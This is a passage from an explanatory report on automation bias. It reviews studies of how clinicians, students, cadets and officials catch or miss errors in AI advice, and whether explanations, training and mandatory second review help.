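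An office that lets only its experts use AI would also lose some of the benefit. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in which general radiologists using AI detected cancer at a rate similar to that of breast imaging specialists. Less specialised clinicians may be the most affected by AI advice, whether it is good or bad.

### Explanations as a safeguard

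Clinicians might spot an AI's faulty conclusions if they could see the reasons for them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked unaided. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

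Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's errors, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the model's advice only partly support this.

| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
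|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it included reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning did much better only when compared with the list, perhaps because naming five options made the list seem complete and discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses.

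The model was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists in that group received better advice. They still did better than the other groups after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reasoning leads clinicians to accept right advice than that it helps them reject wrong advice.

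In an earlier randomised trial, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model, reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, and the improvement could be due to chance. The heatmaps could have exposed the bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but only if clinicians noticed this and understood what it meant.

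The two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A doctor can check the claims in a paragraph of medical reasoning against the scan, whereas a heatmap shows which parts of the scan influenced the model's output but not how the model interpreted them. Neither trial found that explanations clearly reduced how often clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with the same kind of advice without explanations.

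Heatmaps did better in a smaller study. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists in Milan followed deliberately altered AI grades 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% of the time with them. All six did the round with heatmaps last, and they could have learned to distrust the system in the months before it. The researchers also altered the grades but left the AI otherwise intact. If the heatmaps still reflected the original grades, they may have conflicted with the false ones in a way that heatmaps for a real error would not.

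Heatmaps may also add little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

### Good advice that clinicians reject

In the experiment on explanations, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The radiologists who saw its reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they still scored below the model's 80%, so at most about half of those rejections can have led to the right diagnosis. They also departed from 6–9% of its right diagnoses. Because the model was right four times as often as it was wrong, even this low rate of departures offset much of the gain from their corrections.

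Physicians have missed much larger gains from AI. Sánchez describes a randomised trial on open-ended diagnostic problems in which physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers, so distrust may not explain the whole gap between 76% and 92%.

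Radiologists' own accounts suggest distrust plays a part. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that flags bleeding inside the skull. Half said they trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Like the Colorado child welfare teams, they seemed to value the AI mainly as confirmation. They had some reason for this, since only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

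Survey answers may not match behaviour. The British screening readers would probably also have denied that an AI could make them miss a cancer they would otherwise have seen. An unmarked image does not feel like a disagreement, so a radiologist who resists every explicit contradiction can still look less carefully where the software has found nothing.

### Learning the true diagnosis

A radiologist who sends a woman for a biopsy can find out fairly soon whether she has cancer, whereas child welfare screeners and bail judges often never find out whether they were right. Clinicians therefore have more chances to learn where their own judgement fails and where the AI's does. None of the studies above tested whether this feedback makes them better at using AI.

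Radiologists also learn quickly about false alarms but slowly, if at all, about missed cancers. When a radiologist clears a woman who has cancer, the mistake comes to light only if the cancer is found later and someone traces it back to the earlier image. In the Swedish trial, about 1.6 women per 1,000 in the AI-supported group had a cancer that surfaced between screening rounds. At that rate, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight such cases, and some of those tumours would not have been visible at the time of screening. This difference in feedback may be one reason the British readers handled the AI's false alarms so much better than its omissions.

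Feedback can also increase deference. A clinician who keeps learning that the AI was right has good reason to trust it, and will then be less prepared for the rare case when it is wrong. Caseworkers who never find out whether a risk score was right have less reason to trust it. This could help explain why clinicians seem to defer more than caseworkers, despite knowing more about outcomes. The kind of evidence may matter just as much, since a caller's account can plainly contradict a risk score, while a radiologist may be unsure whether a faint shadow is there.

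A biopsy can confirm some diagnoses but not autism, so a paediatrician deciding whether to refer a child is in some ways more like a child welfare screener than a radiologist.

Confirmed diagnoses may be most useful to the hospital. If it records them alongside the AI's output and the clinician's decision, it can apply the first section's test of whether review does more good than harm. It would need to follow up patients whom both the AI and the clinician cleared, because otherwise its records would miss the errors that clinicians are least likely to notice.

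## Whether training individuals makes them catch more AI errors

There is little evidence that general teaching about AI helps people spot wrong outputs. Practice with a tool that visibly fails has helped more than a warning, though mainly with the kind of failure people practised on. The experiments so far have tested students, cadets and physicians rather than caseworkers or judges.

A course can teach officials that the tool makes mistakes, make them rely on it less across the board, or help them spot which outputs are wrong. These effects are easy to confuse, but only the third improves sensitivity. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, but knowing this did not protect them from its errors.

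### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The trial's entry criteria, listed in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required hands-on practice.

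Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using the usual reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments then graded the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

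| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors planted in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the averages probably understate the effect on those who did.

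The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead trained physicians, but the physicians probably got most of the cases with planted errors right. They ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, assuming they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice.

The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or far more. To measure the effect of training, the researchers would have had to randomise who took the course as well as the errors.

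The trial also had no group working without AI. The comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. A sister trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that this loss could be large. In that trial, 58 trained physicians in Pakistan worked through up to six cases, and those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without. If unaided physicians would have scored as low on Qazi's cases, even the flawed advice may have been better than none. This is only a possibility, because the two trials had separate samples and may have used different cases.

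The sister trial's report concludes that AI education is critically needed, but this trial had no untrained group either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the American study mentioned in the previous section, access to GPT-4 barely raised physicians' scores. The contrast with the Pakistani physicians does not show that training made the difference, because the Americans scored about as well without a model as the Pakistani physicians did with one, and so had less room to improve. Even the trained physicians scored 11.5 points below the model working alone, so they missed or rejected some of its good advice.

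#### The reply by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu

In a published reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If they are right, a physician might lose just as many points after bad advice from a colleague, and the effect is not specific to AI.

The trial does not test this objection, because none of the physicians received the same errors from a human adviser. Other experiments give it some support. Dutch citizens in the experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc followed an algorithm's scores about as often as consultants' scores, and the West Point cadets described below changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst.

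The reply casts more doubt on the label "automation bias" than on the practical warning. A hospital has to worry about wrong AI advice even if a colleague's wrong advice would do as much harm, and one faulty model can mislead every physician who uses it. The reply does affect what a course should teach, because if people are vulnerable to wrong information in general, practice in testing any advice against the patient's symptoms may help more than lessons on how language models work.

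### West Point cadets and the public

A study of people with and without military training seems to support training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

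Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

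Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in high-stakes decisions, including decisions with AI, made them better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. West Point selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public sample. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

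The most important difference between the groups is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52%, and guessing would give about 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system the researchers describe as extensively tested. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill too roughly for the adjustment to remove the influence of skill.

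The results also give little support to the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25), but in the statistical model people with higher scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The index is crude, with only two quiz questions on knowledge. Still, the result makes selection, skill at the task and general military training more likely explanations.

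The cadets do not seem to have simply resisted changing their answers. If half the advice was right, as the design implies, they switched to the AI's right answer in about 11% of the rounds where it was right, compared with about 10% for the public. The cadets probably had fewer wrong first answers to change, so they may have accepted good advice at least as readily as the public. The paper reports equal "algorithm aversion" in the two groups, but its totals suggest that this measure included people who kept a first answer that was already right.

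The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whatever caused this result, an office can act on it by telling officials how thoroughly their system has been tested.

Job experience can produce a similar gap without a course on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made tutoring decisions with AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors also got the answer wrong 66% of the time, and the online participants 75.5%.

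### Experiments that vary the training

Researchers avoid the selection problem by assigning training at random. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did so with Estonian students in their final year of school. One group read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other read only a general introduction. The 36 students in the analysis then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

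| | Rejected wrong recommendations | Rejected right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy text (19 students) | 51% | 37% |
| General introduction (17 students) | 44% | 19% |

The rise in rejections of wrong advice could easily be due to chance, while the rise in rejections of right advice was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 with the literacy text and 0.7 without it. It looks like people given the text relied less on advice in general and didn't get better at spotting errors.

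Rejecting a wrong answer also helped only when the student could find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong recommendations but solved only 22 of those puzzles. They also rejected 41 correct recommendations. Overall, they got 43% of the answers right, while always copying ChatGPT would have given them 50%.

The experiment is too small to rule out a useful benefit. The students spent about four minutes on the text, and the researchers excluded five people who had skimmed it, which made the groups less comparable. The design also penalised students for rejecting ChatGPT's recommendations, because a rejected answer disappeared from their options and they could no longer choose it, even if it was right.

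Earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023), in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who reduced over-reliance by warning people that a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. That warning may have worked because it told people when to be suspicious. A warning to child welfare screeners about families new to the county would be similarly specific.

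A longer course changed what pupils did. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school with pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot and a suggested prompt for each. Half of these prompts left out important information, which made poor answers likely.

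Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. Their final marks were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Even so, Clerc and colleagues could not establish that the pupils had become better at telling good prompts from poor ones, because the difference in d′ for that task (0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without) could be due to chance. The workshop may have taught pupils to act on doubts they already had, which would be valuable for officials too. The junior radiologists in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues lost some confidence in misleading estimates but often followed them anyway.

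The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The results also don't show whether the habit would last a term.

### Practice with a tool that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides the most direct comparison between warning people that an aid can fail and letting them experience its failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about the misses.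 The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and later diagnosed another one wrongly. The results cover 23 students.

| | Only warned of failures | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

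Students who had experienced missed faults looked at the instruments more often when the aid reported nothing, about 19 times a minute compared with 14, but they were no better at rejecting the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People apparently learned which function of the aid to distrust. In an experiment from the 1990s, covered in the next section, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

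Practice prevented most of the omission errors at the first missed fault, but a warning alone did not work for most of the students who received it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reached the well-known conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results for practice suggest that this conclusion is too strong for training in which the tool fails.

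Students who had practiced no longer had an advantage at the second missed fault, probably because the other students had learned the same lesson from the first. This makes the benefit of staged failures look small in a simulation. The benefit may be much larger for child welfare screeners and radiologists, who may never learn of a case they missed.

An office using AI summaries could have caseworkers read a summary, decide a past case, and then see the page that the summary left out. It would need separate exercises for false statements and omissions. The students practised and took the test on the same day, so an office would also have to find out how often to repeat the exercises. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an aid's failures changed people's behaviour more than its reliable performance did. That is encouraging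 for training, but laboratory sessions cannot show how months of correct outputs would affect caseworkers.

### Feeling literate

Asking staff whether they learned something from a course, as offices often do, is a poor test of whether they will catch errors. The students who read Puppart and Aru's text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, yet they rejected more of its correct answers. Among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI, including its limits and reliability, had almost no correlation with final marks (0.01).

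*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) examined how well people recognise AI-generated videos. People who rated their own AI literacy higher performed better, but they also overestimated their performance by more, thought too highly of their rank among other participants and were too certain of their answers. These are correlations, so they do not show that training causes overconfidence, but they suggest that the staff member most confident about AI may not be the safest choice to check its outputs alone.

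Scores on an AI literacy scale can also rise without an improvement in the specific skill an office needs. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model in training scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups did not differ significantly on the scale's items about recognising AI persuasion and its influence.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seemed to notice that it had influenced them but not whether it had made them more accurate. All the students heard the lecture,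 so the study cannot show what effect it had.

An office can test a course better with past cases whose right answers it knows. The test should include both right and wrong AI outputs, because someone who rejects everything would get full marks on a test made up only of errors. Comparing trained staff with colleagues still waiting for the course would show whether training had made them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or only more suspicious. Repeating the test some months later with a different tool would check the claim that training lasts and carries over to other tools.

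### The training that safeguards need

Officials still need training when structural measures are in place, but the measures change what they have to know. A fifth of the spacecraft students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A rule requiring people to consult the evidence would not have helped these students, because they had already consulted it.

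A display can fail in a similar way. In Douglas County, for example, child welfare teams never discussed the probabilities on their screen. A display of uncertainty can help only if officials know what the number refers to and what to do differently when it is high.

Second reviewers need enough skill at the task to reach their own conclusion, and need to know which errors the software tends to make. The clerks who now review draft orders for Judge Wingate have to know that an AI tool can invent a quotation from a real case, or they may check only that the case exists. Officials who record disagreements have to describe their reasons consistently enough for someone else to use them. The managers who read those records need to know some statistics so they do not mistake a high override rate for good judgement.

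Much of this training is shorter and more specific than a general course on AI. A caseworker may need an hour on one score and its known faults, while the person who audits the system needs far more. Managers also have to set workloads that leave time for checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and a course for caseworkers addresses only the users.

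## Whether a mandatory second review catches what the first misses

A second reviewer usually catches some of the errors the first one misses, but fewer than simple arithmetic suggests. In laboratory experiments, pairs who shared responsibility for checking an automated system often did no better than one person, though they did better when each expected individual feedback. Two US agencies got little protection from a second layer of review. Breast screening programmes have long used double checks, and recent trials there suggest that AI can take over much of the second reader's work.

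### The arithmetic of two reviewers

The official in the first section's worked example corrected 60% of the AI's errors and missed 40%. If an equally good colleague checks the same cases independently, the colleague will miss 40% of the errors the official missed, so together they miss 16% of all the errors (0.4 × 0.4). Engineers use the same calculation when they duplicate machine parts. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) gives the example of a component that fails one time in ten. With an independent duplicate, both fail one time in a hundred.

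The two reviews are independent only if the colleague is just as likely to catch an error that the official missed as one that the official caught. But two people often miss the same kinds of errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

Suppose 100 AI summaries each contain a serious fault. In 20 of them, the AI left out an important page, which nobody who relies on the summary can notice. The other 80 contain a false statement that a careful reviewer has a 75% chance of catching. One reviewer would miss all 20 omissions and about 20 of the false statements, 40 faults in total. A second reviewer who relies on the same summaries would catch about 15 of those false statements but none of the omissions, leaving 25 faults. If the second reviewer caught 60% of all the faults the first missed, only 16 would remain. More faults would remain if each reviewer made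 less effort.

| Two reviewers | Chance that each misses a false statement | Faults that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | Does not apply | 16 |
| Same blind spot, full effort | 25% | 25 |
| Same blind spot, less effort | 40% | 33 |
| Same blind spot, much less effort | 50% | 40 |

In the last row, the office pays two people and catches no more than one careful reviewer would. Adding more people who read only the summary would not catch any of the 20 omissions, but one person who read the original file could find some.

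Cymek and colleagues also describe a model by Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In this model, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

### Who wins a disagreement

A second reviewer can also override correct outputs, so the value of the review depends on what the office does when the two reviewers disagree. The next table assumes the same official, who overrides 5% of the AI's correct outputs, and adds colleagues who are equally good and fully independent. The AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases.

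| Rule | AI errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 42 | 92.6 | 100.6 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 18 | 2.4 | 34.4 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 32.4 | 6.9 | 24.5 |

With the same people and the same AI, the office can make twice as many errors as the AI alone or half as many. The last two rows are optimistic, because reviewers who tend to miss the same errors would get results closer to a single reviewer's.

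The best rule also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If leaving an AI error in place did about four times as much harm as introducing a new one, letting either reviewer override the AI would be better than requiring both to agree. It would also be better than bringing in a third person if the ratio were about nine. A child welfare office that worries mostly about missed danger might accept these ratios for low scores, but probably not for high ones.

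Some offices effectively require both people to agree without describing it that way, as Allegheny County did with its "mandatory" labels. If an office sends only overrides to a second person, that person can stop a bad override but never sees the AI errors that the first person accepted, so the review does not guard against automation bias.

### Pairs in the laboratory

In a follow-up to the cockpit experiment described in the first section, Skitka tested 48 students alone and 96 in two-person crews. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each crew, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring the display and also solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

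The crews missed about as many unannounced events as the students working alone, and followed about as many wrong directives. Across the whole experiment, the averages were 1.85 of six events missed and 3.25 of six wrong directives followed. If one student misses 1.85 events on average, two students working independently should both miss only about 0.6. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected a drop that large, though not necessarily a smaller one.

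The co-pilots had little chance to help because they were busy with arithmetic and could not press the buttons themselves. Skitka also did not measure how closely each person monitored the gauges. As Cymek and colleagues point out, the results therefore cannot show whether people put in less effort because they had a partner.

In the same experiment, Skitka told some participants that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. Another group had to verify every directive and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

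| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus an explanation of both kinds of error | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, a better result than the warnings in the previous section achieved. But it did not reduce omission errors, where people have no cue to check. The instruction to verify had no reliable effect on its own, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen. An office that only tells a second person to check the first person's work relies on much the same kind of instruction.

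#### Checking less because a partner is checking

Cymek and colleagues measured effort directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's reports on 144 occasions by opening the raw data. Half did this alone, and the others believed they shared the task with a partner in the next booth. Partners could not talk or see each other's work, and they were told that the researchers would evaluate only the team's performance.

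Participants working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner each checked 85. Between them, two partners covered 125 reports, which was not significantly more than one person managed alone. By a rough calculation, they would have covered about 137 if each had worked as hard as the solo participants. The pairs therefore lost about half of the possible gain through reduced effort. With so few participants, the remaining gain could be real despite not being statistically significant.

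The gap in effort grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more reports over time and people with a partner checked slightly fewer. The pairs' advantage was clearest in roughly the first eight minutes. This is a bad sign for an office that plans to use two reviewers for years, though a 48-minute session is too short to show whether the decline would continue.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek tested whether expecting individual feedback keeps people from monitoring less carefully when they work in pairs. When participants expected only their team's performance to count, each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than someone working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment, they monitored about as carefully as people working alone,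 and the pairs did better than one person.

A 25% drop in each person's detection rate would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If partners missed failures independently, the drop would cancel that benefit only if someone working alone already found about nine in ten failures. So either the solo participants found that many, or partners tended to miss the same failures.

All of these participants worked in artificial settings, where an error harmed nobody. A supervisor who signs off on a child's removal has much stronger reasons to take care, but is also busy and reviewing a colleague whose work is usually good.

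### Supervisors and the immigration detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has a risk tool that advises officers on whether to detain or release people. Until 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. The agency then changed it so that it never recommended release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect, and found that releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions.

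Officers could still order a release against the tool's advice. But they followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, even though it now recommended detaining some people it would previously have recommended releasing. When officers did order a release against its advice, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

The people in custody presumably did not become more dangerous overnight, so a supervisor judging each case on its facts should have approved about as many releases as before. Instead, the supervisors' reviews added to the effect of the change. Supervisors had full authority to reverse any decision, and they more often reversed officers who had disagreed with the tool.

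The supervisors were not necessarily showing automation bias. They may have understood the change as an order from above to detain more people, which would fit Hausman's description of risk assessment as policy. The officers' remaining releases may also have been harder to justify on average, because the tool no longer supported the easy ones. A lower release rate does not necessarily mean more mistakes either, since that depends on how much risk the agency should accept. Whatever the supervisors' reasons, an agency cannot count on a second reviewer to resist a change in the tool if the reviewer treats its output as the standard for a correct decision. The next section covers how officers' disagreements led the agency to alter the tool.

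### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The best field evidence on second review comes from people checking other people's work without AI. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals of benefits rulings. For nearly 15 years, full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

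*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to compare those the Board had randomly chosen for review with the rest. It found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals succeeded, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

Meanwhile, the Board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had considered free of error, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back to the Board. The reviewers therefore often approved decisions that a court would not. The three-quarters figure can't be applied to all decisions, because veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the weaker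 ones more often.

Ho and colleagues think the review's design caused the problem. The review had to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate by which others judged the Board, and each error the reviewers recorded lowered that rate. The Board counted errors very leniently. David Ames, a co-author of the study who once ran the review, called the result "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". In the terms of the first section, the reviewers needed very strong evidence before objecting. An accuracy rate of 91–95% implies that they faulted only five to nine drafts in every hundred.

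The reviewers also could not change a decision themselves. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that the Board monitor whether judges corrected the errors reviewers pointed out. Under a procedure from December 2024, judges have ten days to reply to each memo saying whether they will make the correction. Board officials say most judges agree to do so. GAO also could not verify the published accuracy rate for two of the four years it examined, and the Board now calls the figure a "quality assurance rate". These changes make it easier to see whether judges accept the reviewers' objections, but not whether the reviewers object to the right things.

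If judges wrote more carefully because any draft might be randomly selected for review, all their decisions would improve, and a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed drafts would miss the benefit. Still, about 80% of the appealed decisions in GAO's more recent data were sent back to the Board, which does not suggest that the judges had become very careful.

An office that reviews a random 5% of its decisions can directly correct only about 5% of its errors, so even an excellent review on this scale would have left most errors in place.

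### Two readers for every mammogram

In UK breast screening, two readers examine every mammogram. Fewer than 1% of the scans show signs of cancer, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026). The second reader may or may not know the first one's decision, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*. If the two disagree, other readers decide in a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate every case in which either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests.

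Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what happens when the second reader can see the first one's marks. Four radiologists in Strasbourg reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reading by either another radiologist or an AI system. The second reader agreed in 303 of 316 readings (96%) where the first had found a cancer, but found the cancer in only 20 of 52 (38%) where the first had missed it. Some of the gap must be because the missed tumours were harder to see, but the first reader's marks may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the image.

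The second readers corrected errors more often when they knew whether a person or the AI had done the first reading (19.1% of cases, against 13.6% when they did not know). Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI, mainly because they removed its false alarms. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

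#### Replacing the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether an AI system could replace the second reader. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, and 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases as they would in practice. Google built the AI and employs several of the study's authors.

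After arbitration, one human reader plus the AI performed about as well as two human readers. Each pair caught roughly half of the cancers, which sounds low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but the researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40%.

Before arbitration, at least one member of the human–AI pair flagged 65.4% of the cancers, compared with 55.7% for two people. The AI seems to have detected cancers that a second person would have missed, although it also flagged more healthy women. The arbitrators then removed nearly all of this advantage by rejecting 93 of the AI's correct recalls, mostly for cancers that nobody had found at the original screening. They also rejected 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each correct recall they rejected.

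The arbitrators could see which opinion came from the AI, so distrust may have played a part. But they also had other grounds for doubt, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 rejected cancer cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location. A second opinion can be right overall and still fail to persuade if the person deciding cannot see what it is based on.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of real screening in which the AI's opinion stayed hidden until the human readers had finished. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women in north-east Scotland as usual and found 106 cancers. The AI flagged for recall another 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Human reviewers looked at those cases again and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four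 of those 11 had already been through arbitration.

This arrangement preserved the readers' independence and found 10% more cancers. It also increased recalls by 11% and readings by 6%. Most of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds, and reviewers were more likely to recall a woman when they spent longer on the review. They may have dismissed obviously harmless marks quickly, or overlooked some cancers because they expected another false alarm. The researchers need three years of follow-up to find out.

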